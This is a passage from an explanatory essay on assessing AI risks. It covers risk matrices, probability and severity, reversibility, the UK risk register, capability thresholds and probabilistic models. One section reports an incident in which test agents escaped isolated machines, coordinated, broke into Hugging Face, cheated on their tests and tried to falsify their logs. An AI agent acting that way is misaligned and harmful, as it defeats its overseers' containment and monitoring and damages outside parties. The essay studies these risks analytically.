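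The probability of an attack depends partly on the defence, so a rating made before a new safeguard can't simply be lowered afterwards. Attackers may turn to another target, whereas reinforcing the buildings in one town doesn't make an earthquake more likely in the next. Probabilities can still be useful, since a bank's analysts can try to predict how hackers will respond to a new safeguard, but a record of past attacks is a poor guide to that response.

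The UK government partly allows for this by assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because malicious threats can change much faster. AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) don't fit neatly into either group. An agent may find a way around a barrier without anyone intending an attack, so the event starts as an accident but then proceeds like an attack.

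### Abilities that outpace the ratings

Changes in what AI can do create a similar problem. Suppose a harm has a 1% chance of happening this year. If that chance stays constant, the chance over five years is 4.9%, which falls in the register's third category. If it doubles every year, to 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, the chance over five years is 28%, which falls in the top category. Two raters who agree on this year's chance can therefore place the harm two categories apart if they disagree about the trend.

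The trend is also hard to predict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that two recent models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, were far above the earlier trend in hacking ability. Even a rater who had carefully extended that trend would have underestimated both models.

More frequent reviews would help, but a sudden change can still occur between them. The UK government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July. Two days later, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers.

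### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately on isolated computers, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* reports that about 1,200 agents formed teams to cheat on their tests, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Cotra was an investigator in an independent inquiry by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

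Past attacks would not have been much help in rating the probability of the Hugging Face breach in early June 2026, a month before it happened. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) notes that earlier attackers had used AI for single jobs such as writing phishing emails, while the AI agent in this breach carried out the whole intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as different from anything the company had handled before.

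But some people had already estimated the probability of this kind of event. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters on a prediction website estimated when an AI would get into systems outside its designated environment. Their median date was July 2028, and they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by the end of January 2027. In June 2026, someone who relied on this forecast and knew that it hadn't happened yet would have put the chance at about 30% or more over the next two years, and higher over the next five. Both figures fall in the register's top category.

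So the event could have received the matrix's highest likelihood rating, even though the break-in came earlier than the forecasters expected. The same forecast implies a probability of only a percent or two for July alone. The two figures are compatible, and the break-in did not show either to be wrong. The severity rating would probably have been low, since the question covered any unauthorised access, however minor.

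The forecast rested on little evidence, though. In an earlier question, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance for roughly the last three weeks of 2024. A 5% chance every three weeks implies a chance of more than 50% over a year, which is hard to reconcile with the later forecast's median of July 2028. The questions and the forecasters differed, but the gap suggests that nobody had a firm basis for either number. A fair rating in June would have been "above 25%, weak knowledge".

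A narrower description would have had a much lower probability. Cotra, a specialist who already knew that several models were involved, began the inquiry without expecting so many agents, their willingness to sacrifice their own results for the group, or their attempts to falsify their own logs. Few people would have listed "hundreds of isolated agents cooperate to attack another company" as a risk at all. Epoch AI similarly argues that the ability to carry out such an attack was foreseeable but the exact details weren't. Toner's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) goes further, as its title suggests. Both pieces appeared after the event, when it was easier to see which warnings had mattered.

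OpenAI had better evidence than any outsider. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. They blocked one route and rebuilt the affected system, but by 8 July the agents had found another way out. The safety of the tests depended on the assumption that the computers were isolated. Marking that assumption in June with a red star, as Goerlandt and Reniers propose for fragile assumptions, would have been more informative to managers than any likelihood category.

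The break-in also shows why a failure rate from separate tests can mislead. Multiplying that rate by the number of agents assumes that the agents act independently. These agents shared what they found, so hundreds of them could use one agent's discovery.

### What one occurrence does to the estimate

On a pure frequency view, a first event raises the record from zero to one, an infinite proportional increase. Treating probability as a degree of belief gives a more useful answer. The rater who thought that 0.1%, 1% and 10% were equally good estimates for some event had an average estimate of 3.7%. If the event happens, the weight on each estimate becomes proportional to its size. The 10% estimate then has 90% of the weight, the 1% estimate has 9% and the 0.1% estimate has less than 1%. The average rises to 9.1%, which moves the risk up a category on the register's scale.

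If the period had passed quietly, the average would have fallen only from 3.7% to 3.5%. One occurrence of a supposedly rare event therefore changes the estimate much more than one quiet period does. If a flood happened in 4 of 100 past periods and then happens again, its estimated probability rises only from 4% to 4.95% (5 in 101), and it stays in its category. Strength of knowledge therefore indicates how far a rating is likely to move when an event occurs.

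This calculation assumes that the next period will be like the last one, which is doubtful. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more tightly and increased its monitoring, which should make a repeat less likely. But it also expects many other companies' models to reach similar abilities soon, which should raise the chance of a similar incident elsewhere.

It's even harder to say what the break-in implies about the likelihood of a catastrophe. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. The percentage describes how close a takeover feels rather than how likely it is, so an analyst can't plot it on the likelihood axis. To convert it to a probability, the analyst would need to estimate the chance of each remaining step.

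### Does refusing to give a number help?

Some critics conclude that analysts shouldn't give probabilities when there is no record of past events. *A holistic framework* (Aven, 2010) reports the researcher Andrew Stirling's view that risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes is irrational and unscientific. The usual reply is that people still have to decide what to do, and that every decision assumes some probability, even if nobody writes it down.

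To test this reply, suppose a company could spend £1 million on better isolation for its tests, which would certainly prevent a £50 million break-in. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 1/50, or 2%. A manager who refuses both to discuss probabilities and to spend the money is acting as if the chance were below 2%. An observer can't infer the manager's probability from the decision, because the manager may have other reasons, such as an empty budget or a belief that the loss would be smaller than £50 million. But the reply is right that refusing to discuss probabilities doesn't avoid the need to judge them.

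Even so, the company may not need a precise number. The choice depends on which expert is right only when the threshold falls inside their range of 0.1% to 10%, as 2% does. If the break-in would cost £10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, which is below the whole range, so the company should pay. If the loss would be only £5 million, the threshold is 20%, which is above the whole range, so it should not.

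In that case, the weak knowledge itself costs the company money. If 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure, the average is 3.7% and the expected loss is £1.85 million, so the company should spend the £1 million. If it could first find out which figure is right, it would pay for the isolation only at 10%, and accept expected losses of £500,000 at 1% and £50,000 at 0.1%. Its average cost would fall from £1 million to about £520,000, so it should be willing to pay up to about £480,000 to find out. A matrix would put this risk in the same cell as a flood with the same costs and a well-established 3.7% chance, although further research into the flood's probability would be worth nothing.

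## What two axes leave out

Many critics would object to a grid with only probability and severity as its axes even if experts agreed on the exact values for every AI risk. Two risks can match on both and still need very different handling, for example because only one of them can be undone. A bank can unfreeze accounts that its AI system froze by mistake, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

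Defenders of the matrix usually reply that a good analyst already counts such differences in the probability or the severity. Krisper notes that many methods leave out people's control over a hazard because better control can count as a lower probability or a smaller impact.

### Longer lists of factors

The German risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn drew up one of the best-known longer lists of criteria. They kept probability and the extent of damage, and added how uncertain the estimates are, how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how long it takes to appear, whether it falls unfairly on some people, and how strongly the public reacts. They used the list to choose a type of response, not to calculate a better score. For example, they put widespread and lasting damage in a class called "Pandora's box", for which they recommended precaution.

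The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, uses four factors: scale, scope, probability and reversibility. In human rights work, scale means how serious the harm is for each person and scope means how many people it reaches, so a matrix's severity axis merges the two. An earlier draft of the method set the initial level of risk from scale, scope and likelihood, without reversibility.

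These are the additions that critics most often ask for:

| Factor | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Whether people can undo the harm, and at what cost | An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but can't recall a published model |
| Exposure | How many people meet the hazard, and how often | Fifty people use a faulty medical chatbot, or five million do |
| Vulnerability | How badly those people would cope | A hospital without paper records loses its AI system for a day |
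| Controllability | Whether people can limit the harm once it starts | An operator can halt an AI agent within seconds |
| Speed of onset | The time between the first sign and the full harm | Agents spread through a network in minutes |
| Detectability | Whether anyone would notice in time | A hiring model quietly rejects older applicants |
| Distribution | Who bears the harm, and whether they also get the benefit | A lender saves money while some borrowers are wrongly refused |

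Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, instead describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether someone means to cause the harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted
- entity: whether people, AI systems or both are acting
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
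- linearity: whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another
- reach: whether the harm spreads to outsiders
- order: whether the harm comes directly or through some earlier effect, such as unrest after mass unemployment

Most of these describe how a harm comes about, not how large it is, and Chin doesn't estimate any probabilities or severities. They are more useful for choosing a remedy. For instance, checking customers' identities helps against deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. Only reach overlaps with the table above, and Chin applies it strangely. Chin labels chemical and biological attacks "internalised", which means that the harm stays mostly with the people involved in the activity, but the victims of these attacks are mostly bystanders.

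### Exposure and control fit inside probability

The defenders' reply works well for exposure, which Guide 51 already counts as part of the probability.

A matrix can reflect differences in exposure without a third axis, because exposure changes the probability of harm. Suppose an AI lane-keeping system sometimes steers wrongly on icy roads. In one country, cars spend 2% of their driving time on ice, the system makes one error per 10,000 hours on ice, and drivers fail to correct one error in ten. The chance of an accident in an average hour of driving is 0.02 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million. Over 300 million hours of driving a year, that is about 60 accidents. In a warmer country where ice accounts for 0.1% of driving time, the same number of hours would produce about three.

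The car safety standard ISO 26262 sets safety levels partly by how much control drivers have. In the tables Krisper reproduces from it, the worst kind of accident in the most common driving situations gets the strictest level, D, when drivers have the least control, but only level B when they have the most. An engineer could get a similar effect by lowering the probability of an accident.

The matrix doesn't show the reason for a rating. Engineers can't tell from the figure of 60 accidents alone whether to make the system more reliable on ice or give drivers a clearer warning. This is a minor loss, because they can keep the calculation next to the matrix. A bigger practical problem is that people measure exposure in different ways. Krisper points out that ISO 26262 lets engineers measure it by either how often a situation occurs or what share of the time it takes up. A car that passes a school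 for ten seconds on every trip has high exposure by the first measure and low exposure by the second.

Loss of control over AI is a failure of controllability, so scoring controllability separately would count the same failure twice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control as a state in which the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Preventing an outcome lowers its probability and constraining it lowers its severity, but reverting it is harder to place on either axis.

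### Reversibility depends on a later decision

How long a reversible harm lasts depends on what people do after it starts. Defenders of the matrix can argue that permanent harm is more severe because it lasts longer, but that works only when the length of the harm is known in advance.

Suppose a company has two AI systems. Each would bring benefits of £800,000 a year for ten years, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do £10 million of damage a year over those ten years. The company runs the first system on its own servers and can switch it off. It would publish the second for anyone to download, and could not then stop the damage. A rater who assumes that both systems stay in use would put them in the same cell, because each has a 10% chance of doing £100 million of damage.

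The company should not publish the second system, because its expected damage of £10 million is more than its £8 million of benefits. The first is worth trying. If the company looks for the flaw after a year and switches off a faulty system, the expected damage is 10% × £10 million = £1 million. The expected benefits are £0.8 million in the first year and 90% × £7.2 million = £6.5 million after that. The expected net gain is about £6.3 million, compared with an expected loss of £2 million on the second system.

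Rating the first system's severity at £10 million, as a defender of the matrix might, is right only if the company checks for the flaw and is willing to lose the income from a popular product. If managers see the low rating and close down the monitoring team, the severity returns to £100 million. The lower rating therefore depends on the decision it was meant to help them make. Managers need to know that the harm is reversible and what they have to do to keep it reversible.

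Detectability matters here too. An employer could switch off an unfair hiring model at any time, but if nobody notices the unfairness for ten years, the model will harm applicants throughout that period.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, treats irreversibility as a separate problem. The committee considers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, difficult to control after release. It lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework. A government could require stronger evidence before any irreversible step without scoring reversibility.

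The two axes also leave out speed of onset, which determines how much time people have to respond. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are set up to handle.

Chin gives an older example of a fast, reversible harm. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, one large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off US shares, and prices rebounded, all in less than half an hour. The Delphi survey of AI experts counted losses above $100 billion as catastrophic. A rater using that threshold would have to choose whether to score the temporary fall or the much smaller lasting damage. A stock exchange deciding whether to install an automatic trading halt needs to know how large the fall was, how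 quickly it happened and how much of it was temporary.

### Who bears the harm

Suppose an AI system that checks benefit claims wrongly stops 2% of payments. In one version, the errors fall evenly on all claimants. In another, they all fall on disabled people, who make up a tenth of claimants and lose their payments 20% of the time. The overall probability and the harm per error are the same, but the second version may break the law and needs a different fix.

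An agency could give extra weight in the severity score to errors that affect disadvantaged people. A system whose errors fall mainly on them would then rank above an otherwise similar one whose errors are spread evenly, but readers couldn't tell from the score whether a system made a few concentrated errors or many evenly spread ones.

In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), departments score seven kinds of impact, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and effects on other countries, and combine the scores into one number. They separately describe in words which vulnerable groups would suffer most, partly because the law requires public bodies to consider equality. These descriptions can't move a risk to another cell of the matrix, but they can change an emergency plan, which is probably where they are most useful.

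### Rating vulnerability in place of likelihood

A probability estimate can include vulnerability, just as it can include exposure. For terrorist and cyber attacks, the officials who compile the British risk register weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine all three into one percentage.

A more radical proposal is to rate vulnerability instead of likelihood. This is attractive for AI because people can inspect vulnerability without a record of past disasters. A hospital can switch its AI system off for an afternoon and see whether the staff cope, which is easier than estimating the chance that the supplier will fail next year. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly studies how long-term trends could bring society into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control.

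As part of its planning, the UK government already builds general capabilities for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties and disrupted services.

But vulnerability is a poor replacement for likelihood when money is short. Suppose the hospital would cope equally badly with a failure of its AI supplier and with a meteorite strike on its server room. A matrix of vulnerability and impact puts the two in the same cell, although the supplier failure is far more likely. The hospital could sensibly buy a backup that covers both, but it shouldn't spend anything on reinforcing the roof against meteorites.

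### More axes are not the answer

If each of the seven factors in the table had five levels, they would produce 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. Including probability and severity, also with five levels each, would multiply that number by 25. A committee could not colour that many cells by hand, so it would need a formula to combine the scores, which brings back the problem of doing arithmetic with ordinal labels.

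Some of the extra scores would also be useless for ranking. Krisper points out that a factor with the same value for every risk can't affect their order, and that a factor strongly correlated with another adds little information. Every extinction risk is irreversible, for example, so a score for reversibility wouldn't help rank them.

A few of these factors make more sense as notes or rules. A team could rate its risks as usual and also write down which harms it couldn't undo, who would suffer them and how long it would have to react.

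### Forty low risks

More information about each risk still wouldn't show how large the risks are in total. Suppose an agency has 40 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a failure costing £1 million this year. All 40 are low risks on the agency's matrix.

Suppose an agency runs 40 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a failure that would cost £1 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, and the chance of more than a handful is tiny. If all 40 systems run on the same supplier's model and would fail together, the chance of any failure is 2%, but it would cost £40 million. The agency's matrix looks the same in both cases because it rates each system separately.

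The grid is only part of the problem. Even a continuous plot with 40 perfectly placed dots wouldn't show whether the failures are linked, and the expected losses total £800,000 either way. Kaplan and Garrick's definition can handle this, because "the shared model fails and takes all 40 systems with it" can be a separate scenario. But someone has to think of including it, and a form that covers one system at a time doesn't encourage that.

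The 2025 British register has a related flaw. To protect secret information, the government groups some risks together and places each group at the average of its members' likelihood and impact scores. Suppose a group contains five kinds of attack, each with an independent 4% chance. The average falls in the 1–5% category, but the chance of at least one attack is about 18%, which belongs in the next category up. The average fairly describes a typical attack in the group, but planners who read it as the chance of at least one attack will badly underestimate that chance.

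### One risk can raise another

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, maps some of the connections that a matrix omits. It links AI to more effective organised crime, larger-scale fraud and more convincing misinformation, as well as to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

These links affect which safeguards are worth buying. Suppose a £5 million safeguard against misuse of an AI model would cut expected losses from cyberattacks by £3 million, from fraud by £4 million and from other organised crime by £2 million. The official responsible for each risk would reject the safeguard because it costs more than it would save on that risk, even though it would save £9 million across all three.

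Officials can include some connections between risks in the ratings. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK government describes how a national power cut could trigger a rapid "domino effect" through other utilities, and gives the power cut a catastrophic impact score. This is the right way to rate the power cut, but its score then includes the loss of water, which the separate entry for water failures also covers. Adding up the entries would count some of the damage twice, and looking at each one alone would miss how the risks combine.

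### Harms without an event

A probability normally belongs to an event, but some harms build up without a specific event. Chin describes gradual loss of control as the result of many AI systems becoming part of the economy until people have little say in it. Climate harm from data centres also accumulates, and Chin writes that no single event triggers it.

Each of Chin's diagrams has to include an event between the hazard and the consequence. For gradual loss of control, the event is AI displacing human labour, which would take years. For a war that grows out of competition over AI, the entry is "Could be triggered by any event". Neither entry helps much in estimating a likelihood.

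Regular reviews can miss harm that builds up gradually. Suppose staff at an agency check 90% of the decisions its AI systems make, and that share falls by five percentage points a year. At each annual review, a rater could reasonably call the next small drop almost certain but insignificant, which is a medium risk on the Australian Government's grid. After ten years the staff check only 40% of decisions, and many of them may have forgotten how to make the decisions themselves, but the risk is still rated medium because no review assessed the whole decline.

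An analyst can turn a gradual harm into an event by choosing a threshold and a date, such as staff checking fewer than half of the decisions by 2035, and experts can then estimate its probability. But 49% is hardly worse than 51%, so the result depends too much on the threshold. A better method is to estimate the chance that the share checked will fall below each of several levels by that date, say 70%, 50% and 30%, which gives a risk curve like Kaplan and Garrick's. Gradual harms are therefore compatible with the two-factor definition, although they fit badly into a single cell. But the curve doesn't show how fast the share is falling or when it will be too late to retrain the staff. A graph of the share over time would be more useful for that.

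The damage to the ozone layer, which Chin uses as a precedent, shows when probability helps. In 1974 scientists proposed that industrial chemicals used in refrigerators might be destroying the ozone, and the probability that they were right was worth estimating. As the evidence grew, that probability approached 100% and stopped being informative. Governments then needed to know how much damage each further year of emissions would do. The treaty to phase out the chemicals came into force in 1989.

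Gradual changes can also make sudden disasters possible. Chin points out that the Flash Crash took minutes but followed a move to automated trading that took years. An analyst could have put the crash on a matrix, but the slow change that made it possible would have been much harder to place.

### Why AI is not on Britain's national matrix

The British government divides national risks into acute ones, which are separate events that may need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do damage over a long period. Only acute risks go on the National Risk Register's matrix. The government classes AI as one of 26 chronic risks.

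The government left AI off the matrix only partly because gradual harms have no single event to rate. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, says the register leaves out all chronic risks so that it is as useful as possible to emergency planners. In the 2025 register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the government adds that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these risks makes the usual assessments of probability and impact less effective. That reason is close to the argument about gradual harms, but it applies to all chronic risks and isn't a finding about AI.

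It also doesn't fit every AI risk. The 2025 register describes AI as having implications for both chronic and acute risks. The AI entry in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers biased decisions, job losses, disinformation and criminal misuse, but doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

In February 2026 a Cabinet Office minister answered a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister said that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, included loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The minister didn't explain why a sudden loss of control should count as chronic.

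The government still classed AI as a chronic risk when it published the 2026 register that July, but AI affects the matrix indirectly because the officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks such as AI make it worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that new entries for cyberattacks on water systems and on data centres both have a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact, which allows for up to 200 deaths. The ratings don't show how much of that likelihood comes from AI.

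By October 2026 the Cabinet Office was working on how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. Such an incident would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, which is a separate event that needs an emergency response. Its probability would be very uncertain, but uncertainty about likelihood does not make a risk chronic. The government could put a sudden loss of control on the matrix, with a wide range for its likelihood, and keep job losses and growing dependence on AI in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

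## Methods proposed instead for advanced AI

The companies whose AI models might escape human control mostly use methods other than a matrix, and researchers have proposed several more. Most of these methods still use probability and severity but without a grid, though one ends with a different grid.

| Method | What it produces | Probability and severity | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A finding that a model has or hasn't reached a level of ability | Not estimated, but needed to choose the threshold and the safeguards | No |
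| Scenario-based risk model | A range of expected losses | Estimated for each scenario | No |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities that change as evidence comes in | Estimated, along with how causes affect one another | No |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | A risk level from 0 to 9 for each scenario | Estimated in bands | Yes |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough | Optional as numbers, but needed to define "enough" | No |

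### Capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a developer must have stronger safeguards in place if tests show that a model has reached a set level of ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

Applying such a rule doesn't require estimating the chance of a disaster, which is an advantage for harms that have never happened. Some thresholds are also precise enough to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of twelve companies, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself. A model reaches this threshold if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace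 for several months.

But an ability is only a source of risk, and how much risk it creates depends on who can use the model. Suppose two models could give a novice the same help with making a pathogen, but one is available to anyone and the other only to 50 laboratories whose staff the company has checked. Both models have crossed the same threshold, but the first is far more dangerous. The companies also have to decide how good their safeguards must be, which depends on how likely a disaster would be with the safeguards in place and how many people it would kill.

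Developers rarely write that judgement down. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies states the risk it will accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it's unclear what probability of such harm it would accept. If a company accepts a 1 in 100 yearly chance of killing 5,000 people, the expected loss is 50 deaths a year, compared with 0.005 if it accepts a 1 in a million chance. Both policies fit OpenAI's definition, although the first allows 10,000 times as much risk.

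Some thresholds also depend on what competitors do. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks in the review let a company take into account that a rival has already released something equally dangerous, since the company's own model would then add little risk. Suppose one reckless company raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1%, and four others relax their safeguards because each would add only 0.2 percentage points. Together, the four raise the total to 1.8%.

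Ziosi and colleagues point out that established risk management begins by setting criteria for how much risk is acceptable. They warn that some newer AI safety practices don't fit this approach and may undermine it. A threshold is hard to reconcile with this approach if the company doesn't state how much risk it will tolerate, because nobody outside the company can then tell whether the threshold is too high.

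### A risk model from hazard to expected loss

A scenario-based risk model makes these judgements explicit. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as laying out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how damaging each path is. The result is the kind of scenario list that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, with each scenario broken into steps. It still defines risk by probability and severity, but without the matrix.

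The method has a long history in nuclear power. A 1975 study of American reactors broke a possible accident into smaller failures and combined their probabilities, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The study's analysts used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure through the safety systems that might stop it.

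Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have adapted this approach. They choose representative scenarios according to who attacks, what they attack and how. For each scenario, they use past data to estimate how often attacks would start without AI, how likely each step would be to succeed and how much damage would follow. Experts then use an AI model's test scores to judge how much its help would change each estimate. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage.

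A small invented model shows how the inputs combine to give an expected loss. The hazard is an AI model that is good at breaking into computer networks, and the harm is ransomware, which locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. The last column shows how the expected loss changes as one input moves across its plausible range and the others stay at their best estimates.

| Input | Without AI | With AI (best estimate) | Plausible range with AI | Expected yearly loss across that range |
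|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,200–2,700 | £54–122 million |
| Chance that attackers get in | 10% | 15% | 12–20% | £65–108 million |
| Chance that they then spread unnoticed | 20% | 30% | 10–60% | £27–162 million |
| Chance that the backups then fail | 25% | 25% | 20–30% | £65–97 million |
| Loss per successful attack | £4 million | £4 million | £3–6 million | £61–122 million |

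Without AI, 5 attacks succeed each year (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25), and the expected loss is £20 million. With AI, about 20 succeed (1,800 × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.25), and the expected loss is £81 million, so the AI model adds £61 million.

A matrix could easily fail to show this change. At least one successful attack is almost certain both before and after AI, and each costs £4 million, so a rater would put the risk in the same cell both times.

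The chance of spreading unnoticed affects the expected loss more than any other input. The model multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the loss, but this one varies by a factor of six and none of the others varies by more than a factor of 2.25. It's also among the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how quickly hospitals start using AI in their own defence. At the low end of the range, defenders have gained more from AI than attackers have, and the expected loss is only £7 million higher than without AI.

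Hospitals can also use the model to compare how much a safeguard would save with the cost of installing it. Backups that fail half as often, for example, would save about £40 million a year.

A risk model can still leave out most of the risk. This one covers ransomware in hospitals but not in schools or water companies, and it omits any kind of attack nobody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues report that many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards against the same attack, but not to show that the total risk is below a legal limit. Ziosi and colleagues add that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

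Some of the workshop's participants doubted that adding more steps to a model is justified when the data are so poor, since the extra detail can make a guess look accurate. Most risk models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

### Bayesian networks

Another weakness of the hospital model, common in current risk models, is that it treats its steps as independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

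Suppose nobody knows how good the model is at hacking. If it's weak, attackers get in 5% of the time and then spread unnoticed 10% of the time. If it's strong, the figures are 25% and 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 15% and 30%, as in the table. Multiplying those averages gives 4.5%, but the chance that attackers do both is (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.50) / 2 = 6.5%. The expected loss therefore rises from £81 million to £117 million.

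A Bayesian network represents such connections in a diagram. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as the model's hacking skill, and arrows show which nodes affect which others. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. In the hospital example, arrows would run from the node for skill to the nodes for getting in and spreading.

The network can also use new evidence. Suppose a strong model passes a hacking test 80% of the time and a weak one passes 20% of the time. If the model being assessed passes, the chance that it's strong rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected loss rises to £182 million. If it fails, the expected loss falls to £52 million. A capability threshold would give only a yes or no from the same test, whereas the network shows how much the result should change the estimate.

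Some of the workshop paper's authors have proposed using such networks to set thresholds based on risk instead of ability. For example, a regulator might require a developer to pause if the chance of a cyberattack causing more than £1 billion of damage in a year exceeds 1%. That rule specifies both a probability and a severity, which amounts to choosing one point on a risk curve.

The tables grow quickly, though. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of these numbers because data is so scarce. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly show hackers responding to a bank's defences and the bank responding in turn. Touzet and colleagues also point out that the diagram itself is a strong assumption and may be hard to check. If the analyst leaves out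 an arrow, better estimates at the other nodes won't correct the mistake.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) give up some depth to cover more risks. They argue that a mediocre answer to the right question is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's features, covering its abilities, its specialist knowledge, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. For each feature, they imagine the highest level that is plausible for the system, keep everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm the system could cause by performing well, such as a well-planned cyberattack, and by performing badly, such as giving bad advice to a power station's operators. They then trace each path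 between the system and the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

To estimate how likely a path is, assessors multiply the chances of its steps. In the simplest version,

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor gives these steps chances of 50%, 4% and 10% over five years. The chance of harm is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. If the harm would kill several thousand people, the assessor looks up the "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" row and the "700 or more deaths" column in a table, and finds a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

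That table is a risk matrix, with nine rows for likelihood and six columns for severity. Of all the methods proposed for advanced AI, this one departs least from the traditional matrix, because it keeps both the two-factor definition and the grid. But before choosing a cell, an assessor must write down the steps, evidence and assumptions behind the rating. For instance, if testers got past a safety filter 30% of the time, that result can support the estimate for one step, provided the assessor explains why the test resembles real use.

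The grid also avoids some of the faults of older ones. Nearly all its likelihood bands cover a factor of ten, and its severity scale separates 3.5 million deaths from 500 million, which the Delphi survey's scale didn't. The grid gives a 7 both to a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 of killing at least 500 million people and to a 1–10% chance of killing at least 40,000. At the lowest probability and death toll in each cell, the expected losses are 500 and 400 deaths, so the equal ratings make sense.

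Range compression remains at the top, however. A 10% chance of killing 3.5 million people and the certain extinction of humanity both score 9, although the expected deaths differ by a factor of more than 20,000. At the bottom, the likelihood scale has no row for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, but this hardly matters in practice because nobody could tell such chances apart.

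A bigger problem is that the final report shows only the highest risk level among the scenarios for each group of features. Suppose ten independent scenarios each have a 0.5% chance of killing several thousand people. Each gets a 5, so the report shows a 5. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 4.9%, which would be a 6. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the highest level so that averaging wouldn't hide the worst scenarios, which is reasonable, but their report card can still understate the combined risk from many moderate scenarios.

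They also acknowledge that assessors still rely on their own judgement, that two teams may reach different risk levels, and that a thorough assessment takes a lot of time and expertise. When they published the method, users had only begun to test an early version of the spreadsheet for carrying it out.

### Safety cases

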